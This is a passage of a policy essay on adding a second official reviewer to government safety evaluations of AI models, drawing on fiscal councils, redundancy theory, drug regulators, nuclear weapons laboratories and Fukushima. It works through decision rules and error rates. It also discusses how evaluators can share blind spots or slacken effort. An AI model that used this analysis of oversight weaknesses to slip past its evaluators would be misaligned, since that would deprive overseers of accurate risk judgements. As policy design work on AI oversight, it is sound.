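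The clearest evidence of political motive comes from forecasts around the euro area's deficit limit. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, governments were supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. From 1999 to 2007 they very rarely forecast a deficit above that limit, although their actual deficits showed no similar tendency to stay below it. Private economists, who had no stake in the limit, were not reluctant to forecast deficits above it. Greece was the extreme case. In 2000 its government forecast a deficit below 2% of GDP for the next year and a surplus within three years, but the deficit then ran at 4–5%. The government kept forecasting steady improvement every year for a decade.

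Frankel and Schreger also found that the gap between official and private forecasts helped predict the official error. For each extra percentage point of GDP by which a government's two-year budget forecast exceeded the private one, the official error was about one point larger on average. The relationship was weaker for one-year budget forecasts and might have been due to chance. A finance committee could therefore have treated a wide gap as a reason to distrust the official figure before the outcome was known. The gap was better at identifying governments that were habitually too optimistic than at identifying the years in which a given government was worse than usual.

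Private forecasters can be biased too. *How Accurate Are Private Sector Fiscal Forecasts?* studied private budget forecasts for nine advanced economies between 1993 and 2013 and found that they were typically too optimistic as well. The economist Aeimit Lakdawala and colleagues identified the political affiliations of 122 American forecasters and found that Republicans predicted higher growth when a Republican was president, and that these forecasts had larger errors. A CBO official told Krause and Douglas that private forecasters often start from the government's projections. Almost all forecasters, public and private, missed the crash of 2008. Frankel and Schreger accept this, and conclude that private forecasts help most when a government is optimistic for strategic reasons and least when all forecasters make the same mistake.

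### Councils that check the government's forecast

As a middle course, Merola and Pérez suggested a national body independent of the government but with access to its information. Many countries have since created such bodies, usually called fiscal councils or independent fiscal institutions, and 29 OECD countries had them by 2021 (OECD, 2024). Most review or endorse the finance ministry's economic forecasts and don't necessarily produce a full set of their own.

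Early attempts to measure the effect of fiscal councils were cautious. In *Independent Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues called their statistical evidence tentative, since many councils were new and no two were quite alike. *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) is the best recent study and much larger, following 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. Because countries set up their councils in different years, researchers can compare those that had just acquired one with those that hadn't yet. This helps separate the councils' effect from shocks that hit every country at once, such as a world recession.

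After a country introduced a council, its government forecast growth, revenue and spending more accurately. Growth forecasts improved within two years, while revenue and spending forecasts took four to five. Metz and colleagues think this delay fits an explanation based on reputation, in which officials change their habits only after others have publicly examined their errors several times.

The councils' apparent success where the CBO apparently failed may be partly statistical, since 55 countries make a far better test than one. Their different jobs may also matter, though this is a guess. OMB and the CBO each had a forecast to defend and a political master to please, so the safest choice for both was to make similar forecasts, even if both were wrong. A council that mainly reviews has less stake in a forecast of its own, and the ministry knows the same reviewers will return next year to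 ask what went wrong. The contrast is imperfect because the CBO also re-estimates the president's proposals. The councils' apparent success may also come from other budget reforms made at the same time. Many European governments created councils under EU laws that tightened several budget rules at once. Comparing countries by date can't separate a council's effect from the effects of such reforms.

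Some of the best evidence for a second adviser comes from bodies whose main job is to check the first adviser's work and publish what they find. This suggests that a second reviewer doesn't have to repeat all of that work.

### Britain tries buying its advice elsewhere

The British government challenged an advisory monopoly more directly. Its 2012 Civil Service Reform Plan said that Whitehall, the central civil service, had "a virtual monopoly on policy development", and set up a Contestable Policy Fund to pay for outside advice. Over three years the fund supported 18 projects in ten departments. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed youth offending teams, the think tank Demos studied housing for older people, and an aviation consultancy looked at the economics of private flying.

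Diamond examined the scheme in *Externalisation and politicisation in policy advisory systems*, using documents and 17 interviews with officials, former political advisers and think-tank staff. The scheme appears to have had little effect on policy. Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, saw little difference between the projects she examined and the research departments were already buying. An experienced observer told Diamond that civil servants could still control which advice ministers saw.

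The most contentious project was about the civil service itself. Francis Maude, the minister behind the reforms, paid the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) £50,000 to study how other countries run theirs. Its recommendations included giving the prime minister a say in appointing the most senior officials and giving ministers larger private offices with staff they chose. A parliamentary committee replied that IPPR had taken features of other countries' systems out of context, and that nobody had asked it whether those countries were any better governed. The prime minister got a limited say in appointments. Five departments tried the larger offices, but the government had dropped the idea by 2015.

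Diamond concludes that the fund was meant to strengthen ministers' control over policy and did little to open policy up to wider challenge. The funding process supports this, since a minister chose the question and a department hired the adviser. The government did not usually commission two answers to the same question and compare them. In the IPPR case, it gave the question to IPPR instead of the civil service, so the minister still had one main source of analysis. If a minister who disliked an AI evaluator's findings could hire a consultancy to look again, and could decide whether to release the result, the minister would have a second reviewer without any increase in public scrutiny.

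Diamond's evidence has limits. It covers one case, several of the interviewees came from the civil service whose influence the fund aimed to reduce, and nobody measured whether the bought-in advice was better. One interviewee, a former head of the Cabinet Office's Strategy Unit, also rejected the premise, saying in February 2012, before the fund existed, that the civil service had never monopolised policy in Britain. Academics had moved in and out of government for decades, parties had research departments, and think tanks supplied ideas.

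The objection is fair for policy in general, where outsiders can study a subject such as pensions using public sources. It's less persuasive for questions that need restricted evidence. No think tank, however clever or well connected, could have tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. A government should therefore pay for second advisers where outsiders can't get the evidence on their own.

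Ministers can also remove a second adviser fairly easily. Marciano and Craft (2023), in *Theorising policy advisory system management*, studied how governments in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand manage their "policy advisory systems", meaning all the people and bodies that advise them. They collected well-known examples, so their work shows what governments can do but not how often they do it. In Canada, Stephen Harper's government created an independent Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2008, and in 2012 it dismantled a national advisory body on the environment and the economy that had existed for about 25 years.

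Marciano and Craft distinguish governments that can rearrange their advisers from governments that depend on them. Britain depended on its advisers in 2019, when it spent almost £100 million on outside advice about leaving the European Union without a deal, much of it from large consultancies, because departments lacked the staff. A government that buys advice for long enough can lose the ability to judge it. An evaluation body that contracted out most of its testing would run the same risk.

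### What carries over to AI testing

Nearly everything economists have measured about second advisers depends on being able to compare forecasts with the actual sums of money within a year or two. Some statements by AI evaluators can also be checked against results. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and by November that prediction had proved wrong. A claim that a model can't complete some task is disproved if another tester gets the model to complete it.

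A judgement that a model is too dangerous to release is much harder to score, since nobody sees what the withheld model would have done. Estimates of the president's budget are also harder to score than forecasts of next year's tax revenue, because Congress then rewrites the budget, and OMB and the CBO divided along party lines on those budget estimates. So if two evaluation bodies answer to politicians who disagree about AI, we should expect them to agree on whether a model broke into a test network but differ on whether that makes it dangerous. Krause and Douglas's theory of imitation supports this prediction. They expect agencies to copy each other most when the people they answer to can soon check the results against an objective measure, which isn't possible with a verdict of "dangerous".

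Reputation would also discourage misses more than false alarms, because misses come to light more often. Two bodies competing to be trusted would therefore both have reason to lean towards alarm, and when they agreed, each would seem to confirm the other. Evaluators who depend on developers' goodwill for access face pressure in the opposite direction, but there's no reason to think the two pressures cancel out.

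The European forecasting results show why it matters where a second reviewer gets its information. In AI, the developer is in the finance ministry's position. It knows how it trained the model, what its own tests found and how the safeguards work, and it has an interest in the verdict. Two reviewers who both rely on the developer's account could miss whatever that account leaves out, even if they rarely talk to each other. A reviewer who works only from the first evaluator's report could similarly pick up the evaluator's bias.

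But AI evaluators have a large advantage over economists, who can't rerun 2008 to test competing forecasts. A second evaluator with access to the model can repeat the first body's test, change the instructions or raise the time limit. If the two bodies disagree about what a model can do, more experiments can often settle the question within weeks. The poor record of rival budget offices is therefore weaker evidence against using a second evaluator to measure what models can do than against expecting one to settle how much risk a country should accept.

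AI evaluators also have less time than fiscal councils to build a reputation. Fiscal councils needed up to five years to improve budget forecasts, and the oldest government AI evaluator is only three years old. A minister deciding about a model this month can't wait that long. But evaluators' predictions could be tested more often. A finance ministry publishes one budget a year, while CAISI has already completed dozens of evaluations. If evaluators attached a few dated predictions to each evaluation (for instance, that no public model will finish a given range before June, or that a testing budget ten times larger won't change the result), they could build a record in a year or two that would take a budget office decades.

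## Combining the verdicts of several reviewers

A government with two reviewers needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. In the example below, adding a second reviewer cuts the number of dangerous models released by four-fifths under one rule and nearly doubles it under another.

Suppose developers submit 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and each reviewer misses 20% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable ones. A government that relied on one reviewer would release 2 dangerous models and hold back 9 acceptable ones. These error rates are invented. Nobody knows the true rates for any AI evaluator, partly because there is no agreed list of dangerous past models.

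### The argument for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau argued for *redundancy* in government in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Redundancy means giving the same task to more than one organisation so that one can catch the other's failure. Reformers of government usually treat such overlap as waste. Landau started from the mathematician John von Neumann's result that a system with enough spares can be more reliable than any of its parts. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes Landau's central claim that it takes only "arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability".

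In the example, one reviewer misses a given dangerous model 20% of the time. If reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, two reviewers both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), three all miss it 0.8% of the time, and four all miss it 0.16% of the time. Each extra reviewer costs about as much as the last but divides the chance that they all miss the model by five.

Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, used this argument to attack lean organisations, which have no spare capacity to absorb a mistake. Chrysler got rid of its parts inventory to save money, and soon afterwards a strike at some of its plants idled 21,000 workers at others that had run out of parts. A Boeing 747, by contrast, carried three inertial navigation systems. Landau and Chisholm wanted independent experts to look for the failures that could destroy a whole programme, and managers to add backups only against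 those. A government that followed this advice would pay for a second opinion on the few tests that could decide a release, but not on routine ones.

A reviewer can make two opposite errors, though, and adding an extra reviewer to prevent one can make the other more common. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA. The agency could launch an unsafe space shuttle, as it did with Challenger in 1986, or ground a safe one. If any one of several officials can stop a launch, fewer unsafe shuttles fly, but more safe ones stay on the ground. Requiring several officials to agree before stopping a launch has the opposite effect.

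Politicians tend to demand that an agency avoid both errors. Heimann's *Acceptable Risks* compares NASA with the Food and Drug Administration, which was likewise told not to delay useful new AIDS drugs or allow a major accident.

### Four decision rules

A reviewer misses a dangerous model with probability *m* (0.2 here) and raises a false alarm about an acceptable one with probability *f* (0.1). We assume for now that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. To "hold" a model means to prevent its release.

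If either reviewer can hold a model, a dangerous one gets through only when both miss it. The chance of that is m², or 0.04, which gives 0.4 misses among 10 dangerous models. An acceptable model gets through only when both reviewers clear it, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)², or 0.19. That gives 17.1 false alarms among 90 acceptable models, almost twice as many as one reviewer would raise.

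If both reviewers must agree to hold a model, both must be wrong to cause a false alarm, so the chance of one is f² and the total number of false alarms falls to 0.9. But a single mistaken reviewer is enough to release a dangerous model, so the chance of a miss is 2m − m², or 0.36. That gives 3.6 misses, more than with one reviewer.

The phrase "both reviewers must agree" can mislead because it can describe either the more cautious rule or the more permissive one. If a law requires both reviewers to agree before a model is released, either of them can hold it. If the law instead requires both to agree before a model is held, one reviewer's objection to the hold is enough to release it.

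With three reviewers, a majority can decide. A dangerous model gets through if exactly two reviewers miss it, with probability 3m²(1 − m), or if all three do, with probability m³. The total probability is 3m² − 2m³, which gives about 1.0 misses. The same formula with f in place of m gives about 2.5 false alarms.

| Rule | Chance of a miss | Misses (of 10) | Chance of a false alarm | False alarms (of 90) | Share of held models that are dangerous |
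|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | m | 2.0 | f | 9.0 | 47% |
| Either can hold | m² | 0.4 | 2f − f² | 17.1 | 36% |
| Both must agree to hold | 2m − m² | 3.6 | f² | 0.9 | 88% |
| Majority of three | 3m² − 2m³ | 1.0 | 3f² − 2f³ | 2.5 | 78% |

A majority vote of three reviewers makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, which neither two-reviewer rule can do. This holds only if the reviewers are right more than half the time. If each of them missed 60% of the dangerous models, the majority would miss about 65%.

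The government needs the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, because otherwise the third can't change the result. In the example, the first two disagree on about 19 of the 100 models, so a majority of three takes about 219 reviews instead of 300, with the same misses and false alarms. This works only if the third reviewer tests the model afresh instead of siding with whichever of the other two has the better reputation.

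A government with more reviewers has more ways to combine their verdicts, such as holding back a model when any two of five object. *Design of Decision-Making Organizations* gives general proofs about how to arrange fallible people to minimize the group's errors.

### When reviewers make the same mistake

All these figures change if the reviewers' mistakes are related. Suppose half of each reviewer's misses have one common cause, such as a time limit copied from the same testing guide. Every reviewer then misses the same one of the 10 dangerous models. Each also independently misses one of the other nine, so it still misses 2 in total. The chance that both reviewers miss a particular one of those nine is 1/9 × 1/9, or 1 in 81, which adds about 0.1 misses across the nine. If either reviewer can hold a model, 1.1 dangerous models now get through on average instead of 0.4.

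Neither reviewer has become less accurate, but the second now catches only 0.9 of the first one's 2 misses, down from 1.6. Hiring more reviewers of the same kind would hardly help. Ten of them, any of whom could hold a model, would still release the one they all miss. If their false alarms were still independent, they would also hold back 59 of the 90 acceptable models.

Shared mistakes reduce misses from 3.6 to 2.9 when both reviewers must agree to hold a model. Reviewers who share mistakes also catch the same models more often, so they overrule fewer of each other's correct warnings.

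Engineers use the Greek letter β for the fraction of failures that have a common cause, so β in this example is 50%. *Common-Cause Failures in Physical AI* (2026) used public information to estimate β for AI-controlled machines with supposedly redundant safety systems, and most of its estimates were above 5%. At 5%, the either-can-hold rule would leave about 0.5 misses, so little would be lost. AI evaluators could easily have a much higher β, since they may test the same version of a model with advice from the same developer. Measuring their β would take experiments designed for the purpose.

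A reviewer is best paired with one who fails on different occasions. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) illustrates this with two weapons that destroy enemy tanks: aircraft and tanks. An army that has both is safer than one with twice as many of either, because tanks can keep fighting when winter storms ground the aircraft, and aircraft can keep flying when the spring thaw traps the tanks in mud.

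For the same reason, a government may do better to hire the less accurate of two candidates as its second reviewer. Under the either-can-hold rule, a candidate who misses 30% of dangerous models for reasons unrelated to the first reviewer's would leave 0.6 misses, compared with 1.1 for a candidate who misses only 20% but shares half of those misses with the first reviewer.

### How reviewers change each other's behaviour

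People may work less carefully when they know that a colleague is doing the same job. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, used game theory to study agencies that have their own aims and decide how hard to work or what policy to pursue, while a politician decides how many of them get the task. Ting found that extra agencies can help a politician whose aims differ from theirs, but that they help less if even one agency already wants roughly what the politician wants. Several agencies can also achieve less than one, because each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

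In the example, one careful reviewer misses about 20% of dangerous models. Two reviewers, either of whom can hold a model, would have to become much less careful before they did no better than that. If their mistakes are unrelated, each would have to miss about 45%. If one dangerous model in ten gets past every reviewer, each would have to miss 40%.

A decline that large could happen without outsiders noticing. Under AISI's 2024 scheme, for instance, a reviewer who knew another body had the same model could set a slightly higher bar for moving from automated tests to expert work.

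Ting also found that a politician may not need a second agency if she can take the job away from the first. A minister could hardly use that threat against a monopoly AI evaluator, because closing it would leave her with no evaluations.

Rivalry can make people work harder too. Blanken and Lepore describe how the United States set up the Livermore laboratory to compete with Los Alamos, the original nuclear weapons laboratory. Their story about the navy's Polaris missile comes from the physicist Edward Teller, who was on the winning side. The navy wanted a small one-megaton warhead, and by Teller's account the Los Alamos representatives said that nobody could build one, while he promised that Livermore would do it in five years. A submarine test-fired the missile in 1962. Blanken and Lepore point out that politicians who couldn't follow the physics could still see which laboratory had been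 right. An AI evaluator would get similar credit for breaking through safeguards that another evaluator had passed.

The best-known warning about adding checkers concerns armed guards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, replied that this could make the sites less secure, because one failure might disable several guards at once, guards might rely on each other to stay alert, and managers who felt better protected might take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guarded site and found support for two of these three mechanisms, including shared failure. The simulated site was simplified and generic, so the result shows that extra guards can reduce security but not how often they do so at real sites.

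A task can also go undone even when nobody is slacking. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) describes a hospital where a new kind of surgery required a drug that similar operations had not. Nobody told the nurse, the doctor was confused about who was responsible, and the electronic record didn't make it clear. Everyone thought that someone else had given the drug, and nobody checked. This happened three times before investigators worked out why. Two AI evaluators could likewise each assume that the other had tested a model with its safeguards off. A second official review, such as the one Japan required for nuclear reactors before the Fukushima accident, doesn't prevent this unless someone writes down who tests what.

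The Challenger launch is an example of the extra risk-taking that Sagan feared. Joints in the shuttle's booster rockets had a main rubber seal, called an O-ring, and a second one as a backup. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) says that managers went ahead in cold weather partly because they believed the backup would hold if the main seal failed. But when the main seal failed, it led the backup to fail too.

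Landau and Chisholm had drawn almost the opposite lesson from the same accident, which they blamed on NASA's pursuit of efficiency at the expense of reliability. Both accounts could be right, since an agency can remove too many safeguards and also trust the rest too much. A minister with two favourable verdicts on an AI model might likewise approve a wider release than she would have with only one, which would cancel some or all of the safety added by the second reviewer.

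### An engineer's objection to redundancy

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks duplication is often a poor way to make things safe. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she lists too much reliance on redundancy among the systemic causes of accidents. Engineers add spares in case parts break, but many modern accidents happen while every part works as its designers intended, because the designers misunderstood the system.

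Her main example is an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst in the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests. The two did react, and gas built up. An automatic system then shut the gas outlet, as its designers intended, to keep liquid out of the chimney where the plant burned off waste gas, and this trapped the gas inside. The pressure relief valves also worked, but the pressure rose too fast for them and the reactor exploded.

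Repeating the old test might have prevented this. Extra operators and valves probably would not have, because the operators would have held the same belief and the valves would have had the same limits. For an AI evaluator, the equivalent of repeating the test is having a second reviewer check whether Zero Energy still resembles a well-defended company, rather than run the same models on it again.

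Leveson also describes an experienced team that searched a fertiliser plant's design for hazards before the plant opened. The team used HAZOP, a standard method that looks for ways a process could depart from normal operation, and recommended 436 actions. Independent reviewers checked the work for gaps, but the analysis still lacked a requirement about a gas supply valve, and that omission contributed to a hydrogen fire once the plant was running. Rechecking an analysis may not reveal what the method tends to leave out. Leveson uses the case to promote STPA, a rival method she helped develop, and acknowledges that scientific comparisons of the two are rare.

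Dulac and colleagues call redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to design for safety, and prefer to remove the hazard. For AI, that might mean leaving dangerous material out of a model's training or limiting who can use the model, so that less depends on anybody's verdict. Developers can do this more easily than governments, whose evaluators usually receive a finished or nearly finished model. Leveson's objection therefore counts strongly against paying for the same evaluation twice, but much less against adding a second reviewer with different methods.

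It is also a reason to distrust precise figures. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that aviation regulators' reasoning about redundancy leads them to predict imperfectly how it works in practice. A government should therefore treat the 0.4 misses in the example as an optimistic estimate.

### Matching the rule to the decision

Blanken and Lepore show that a second unit is worth buying when (1 − p)pV is greater than C, where p is each unit's probability of success, V is the value of success and C is what a unit costs. If p is 0.8, it is worth paying up to 16% of the harm a dangerous model would do for a second independent reviewer. This test leaves out false alarms, which makes sense for weapons because little is lost when a second missile hits a tank that is already burning. A government also has to count the benefits lost when acceptable models are held back.

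Compared with one reviewer, two reviewers who can each hold a model prevent 1.6 misses and add 8.1 false alarms. Ignoring the second reviewer's salary, this is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 5 times as much harm as a false alarm (8.1 divided by 1.6). That threshold rises to about 9 if half of the misses have a common cause, and to about 56 if mistakes are unrelated but only 1 model in 100 is dangerous instead of 10. People who disagree about whether one reviewer should be able to stop a release may therefore be disagreeing about how many models are dangerous.

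A majority of three results in the least total harm of the four rules when a miss is between about 0.6 and 23 times as harmful as a false alarm. With the common cause, the upper limit rises to about 74, because the either-can-hold rule loses most of its advantage in catching dangerous models but still produces just as many false alarms.

No one can calculate these ratios accurately for a real model, but for some decisions they are clearly very high or very low. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't get them back, so a miss is permanent and either reviewer should be able to hold the release. Either reviewer should also be able to trigger a warning to people who defend computer networks, because a mistaken warning causes them some unnecessary work, while a missing one could leave them open to attack.

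A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable within hours of the government's order. This limits the harm from a problem the reviewers miss, although a lot of harm can happen before anyone notices. A majority vote of three reviewers seems the best default here.

A false alarm does much more harm when it leads to the withdrawal of a model that many people already depend on, so a long ban should normally need two reviewers to agree. The Fable ban came closer to letting any one reviewer block a model, since officials acted on Amazon's warning although four other groups of testers had raised no such alarm. With five reviewers, that rule would block 37 of the 90 acceptable models in the example.

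A short hold does less harm than a long one, so a government can also require more agreement to continue a hold than to start one. Either reviewer could hold a model for two weeks while a third tested it, and after that the hold would continue only if two of the three supported it. In the example, about 15 acceptable models would be delayed by two weeks, and only 2.5 would stay on hold after that. The government would also need a rule for when the third reviewer hasn't finished in time. If the developer can withdraw the model later, the hold could expire. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the hold should continue until the third verdict arrives, because otherwise the developer could publish them just by waiting for the deadline to pass.

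## Setting up a second reviewer inside government

A government that wants a second official opinion on an AI model can have another body evaluate the same model from the start, have someone check the first body's work, or appoint a standing panel of experts who can raise an alarm. Drug regulators and weapons laboratories have long used parallel assessment, Japan once relied on a second check of its nuclear reactors, and the European Union has had an AI panel since June 2026.

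| | Full parallel assessment | Review of the first body's work | Standing panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | A second team with its own access to the model | A few specialists and the first body's raw records | Part-time experts, and an office that acts on their alerts |
| Cost | Nearly that of the first team | A small fraction, depending on how much it reruns | Low |
| Speed | Adds little testing time, but some time to compare results | Adds days or weeks after the first body finishes | Slow to set up; adds no delay to routine cases |
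| Can catch | Errors in testing, elicitation and interpretation | Faulty reasoning, configuration mistakes, overstated conclusions | Dangers that nobody had the job of looking for |
| Tends to miss | Whatever both teams took from the same source | Tests that the first body never thought of | Anything visible only to someone who has the model |

### Two teams for one medicine

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the whole European Union. For an ordinary new drug, its committee on human medicines picks one member as *rapporteur*, to lead the assessment, and a member from another country's delegation as *co-rapporteur*. Each has a team of assessors, mostly from national medicines regulators. According to the EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the two teams study the company's evidence and write separate reports. Other committee members then peer-review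 both reports, checking that the reasoning is sound without assessing the drug again themselves. The reports are merged at a meeting into one, with a single list of questions for the company, and the committee adopts it by day 120.

After the company answers, the teams update their assessment and the committee gives its opinion by day 210. If members can't agree, the majority decides, and the European Medicines Agency publishes the dissents with the dissenters' names. The 210 days don't include the time the company spends preparing its answers, so the process usually takes about a year. The agency says a reform of EU law will cut the 210 days to 180.

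Using two teams adds little to this time because they work simultaneously. They deliver their reports at about day 80, which leaves 40 days for comments, merging and discussion. A single team's report would also need some of those 40 days. The American executive order allows 30 days, which in the same proportions would give two AI evaluators 20 days to test a model and 10 to compare results. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so this seems workable if both teams get the model at the start.

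Under a fee regulation that the European Union (2024) adopted, a company pays €865,200 to have a drug with a new active substance assessed. The first team, led by the rapporteur, gets €272,200 of this, and the second team, led by the co-rapporteur, gets €237,100. The second team therefore costs 87% as much as the first, but only 27% of the whole fee, since the agency has to run the committee and the procedure anyway.

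The European Medicines Agency doesn't assign a second team to every drug. The law allows its committee to appoint a co-rapporteur but doesn't require it. Under the agency's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles* (2025), generic medicines get one rapporteur, and since March 2025 the agency has been piloting a single rapporteur for some close copies of biological drugs. An AI evaluator could likewise assign two teams to new frontier models and one to minor updates. But it would need a quick test to confirm that an update was minor, since one version of Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's Cooling Tower range and a later version sometimes finished it.

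The same rules cover a conflict of interest that AI evaluators also face. EMA advises companies on developing their drugs, and a committee member who coordinated that advice should not normally lead the later assessment. If nobody else has the expertise, the committee can make an exception for the rapporteur or the co-rapporteur, but not for both. AI evaluation bodies help developers improve their safeguards and then judge the results, so they could adopt this rule almost word for word.

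EMA's two teams can correct each other's misreadings, but they read the same file from the company. They can recommend inspecting a factory or trial site but don't run their own trials, so both could miss an awkward result that the company left out. AI evaluators are better placed because they can produce new evidence, though only about questions they think to ask.

In a recent pilot covering 11 drugs, the European Medicines Agency had companies fill in the factual parts of its assessors' report templates. The *Revamp pilot report* (2026) found that assessors kept much of the text (a median of 74% in the sections on whether the drug works). But most said that it saved them no time, because they had to verify it, add what was missing and delete promotional language, although the tables did save time. An AI safety evaluator could therefore accept a developer's test results as tables and write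 its own account of what they mean.

A second team probably adds more if its members have different training from the first. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval* counted 155 disagreements inside the agency over new drugs between 2011 and 2015. Only 18 were between reviewers in the same discipline, and the other 137 were between disciplines or involved managers. Staffing may explain part of the difference, since two statisticians can't disagree on a case that has only one. But if a government already has a laboratory of machine-learning researchers, it might learn more from a second team that includes people who defend real computer networks.

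### Two laboratories without a decisive test

Evaluators who call an AI model too dangerous to release cannot easily check whether they were right, whereas doctors eventually learn a good deal about whether a drug was safe. The designers of American nuclear warheads have a similar problem. They must tell the government each year whether the weapons would work, but the United States stopped exploding warheads in tests in 1992.

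Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design the explosive part of the warheads, rely mainly on computer simulations. *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (National Academies, 2015) explains that they have kept their methods different, using separate codes and physical models, including models of how plutonium behaves. Both laboratories have more confidence in a result when their simulations agree. If the simulations disagree, the teams look for the cause, and both usually end up with a better model.

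In 1996 and 1997 the laboratories tried something close to a full parallel assessment. Two independent teams each reviewed the design, test history and condition of a single warhead, the W76, to decide which parts needed replacing. The laboratories did not repeat this, and moved to smaller reviews that people found less cumbersome.

The two laboratories' current review system began in 2008. For each warhead, a team from the laboratory not responsible for it makes an assessment using its own models. The team reports directly to the director responsible for the warhead, who also receives a reply from that laboratory's own designers and uses both in an annual letter on the state of the weapons. No funding depends on the outcome. Current and former directors told the National Academies' committee that the system works because neither laboratory wins or loses. The system achieves candour by keeping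 the findings for the director's use, but this does little to help outsiders contest them. If two AI evaluators reviewed each other only in private, their work would improve, but Parliament or Congress would be no better able to challenge it.

Outside reviewers have caught errors. In-house reviews at Sandia, a third laboratory, which designs the non-nuclear parts, had missed a mathematical error in a safety signal. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found it, and the Air Force made changes. In another case, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how plutonium ages, and someone with a background in nuclear fuel suggested a method that both adopted.

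The National Academies' committee found few reviews that had led to major changes of course, and no clear case in which reviewers had missed a problem. The lack of known misses is weak evidence, though, because nobody has exploded a warhead to test the reviewers' conclusions. The committee thought the greatest benefit might come before the review, when designers recheck their calculations for the presentation and notice their own mistakes. AISI might have found the configuration mistake in Zero Energy earlier if it had been preparing to show the set-up to a rival.

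These reviews take up a lot of time, as each laboratory takes part in about 800 a year. About half involve only its own staff. Keeping two laboratories different also takes effort, because staff move between them and officials encourage them to share codes. Some observers fear this will make their judgements less independent.

Open rivalry has also caused trouble. When Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, each team had to criticise the other's design in front of defence officials at a large early meeting. Both designs improved, but a National Academies committee found in 2015 that the laboratories still resented the episode. The committee recommended that competing scientists exchange and answer criticisms among themselves before presenting anything to outsiders. AI evaluators could do the same, provided each recorded its verdict first. Otherwise the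 exchange might remove a disagreement that the minister ought to hear about.

### Japan's double check

Few countries can maintain two full laboratories, but a second body can check the first one's assessment, as happened with nuclear reactors in Japan. When a company applied to build a reactor, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) examined the application, and the Nuclear Safety Commission then reviewed NISA's examination. International Business Times noted that NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted industry, while the Commission answered to the cabinet. The second reviewer was therefore outside the ministry with the most obvious interest in approving reactors.

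In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which concluded that the disaster was man-made. Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* summarises the commission's central finding as long-standing collusion between the regulators and the industry.

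The inquiry found that officials and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could threaten the site. Regulators had told power companies they didn't need to plan for a long loss of all electricity, then asked the companies to write the justification. NISA handed over the evidence only after the inquiry used its legal power to demand it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. NISA had also left precautions against severe accidents voluntary. In 2006 it gave companies until 2009 to recheck their plants' resistance to earthquakes, but TEPCO produced only incomplete interim reports.

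A second reviewer adds little, even from a separate part of government, when both reviewers rely on the reasoning of the company under review. If NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission both accepted the industry's view that a long blackout was too unlikely to matter, the Commission would have found nothing wrong in a careful check of NISA's paperwork, because both had taken the same error from the industry.

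Japan's experience doesn't prove that checking another body's work is useless. The six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were first licensed before Japan created the Nuclear Safety Commission in 1978, so the double check never applied to the original decision to build there. The failure came later, when someone should have reopened old conclusions in light of new knowledge about tsunamis. The fiscal councils described earlier also mainly checked others' work, but they repeated their checks each year. Japan abolished both nuclear bodies in 2012 and replaced them with a single regulator outside the economy ministry.

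An AI version of this check would need the first body's raw records, the right to rerun some tests, and an expiry date on old verdicts. A reviewer could have seen from the Zero Energy records that the models reached internal systems without breaking in. A competent reviewer could probably do this work in a week or two. A few reruns would have cost little, but reruns on the same range would not show whether the mock company resembled a real one.

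### The European Union's AI panel

The EU's scientific panel advises the AI Office on which models pose systemic risks and how to evaluate them, and warns the office about dangers. It doesn't routinely test models or check evaluations. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) invited applications on 16 June 2025. The Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026, ten months after developers of general-purpose models became subject to duties under the AI Act.

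The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, most of them academics. They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. They sign a confidentiality declaration, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, whose members include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models. People like Hobbhahn know how evaluations go wrong, but some have also worked with the developers the panel may have to warn about.

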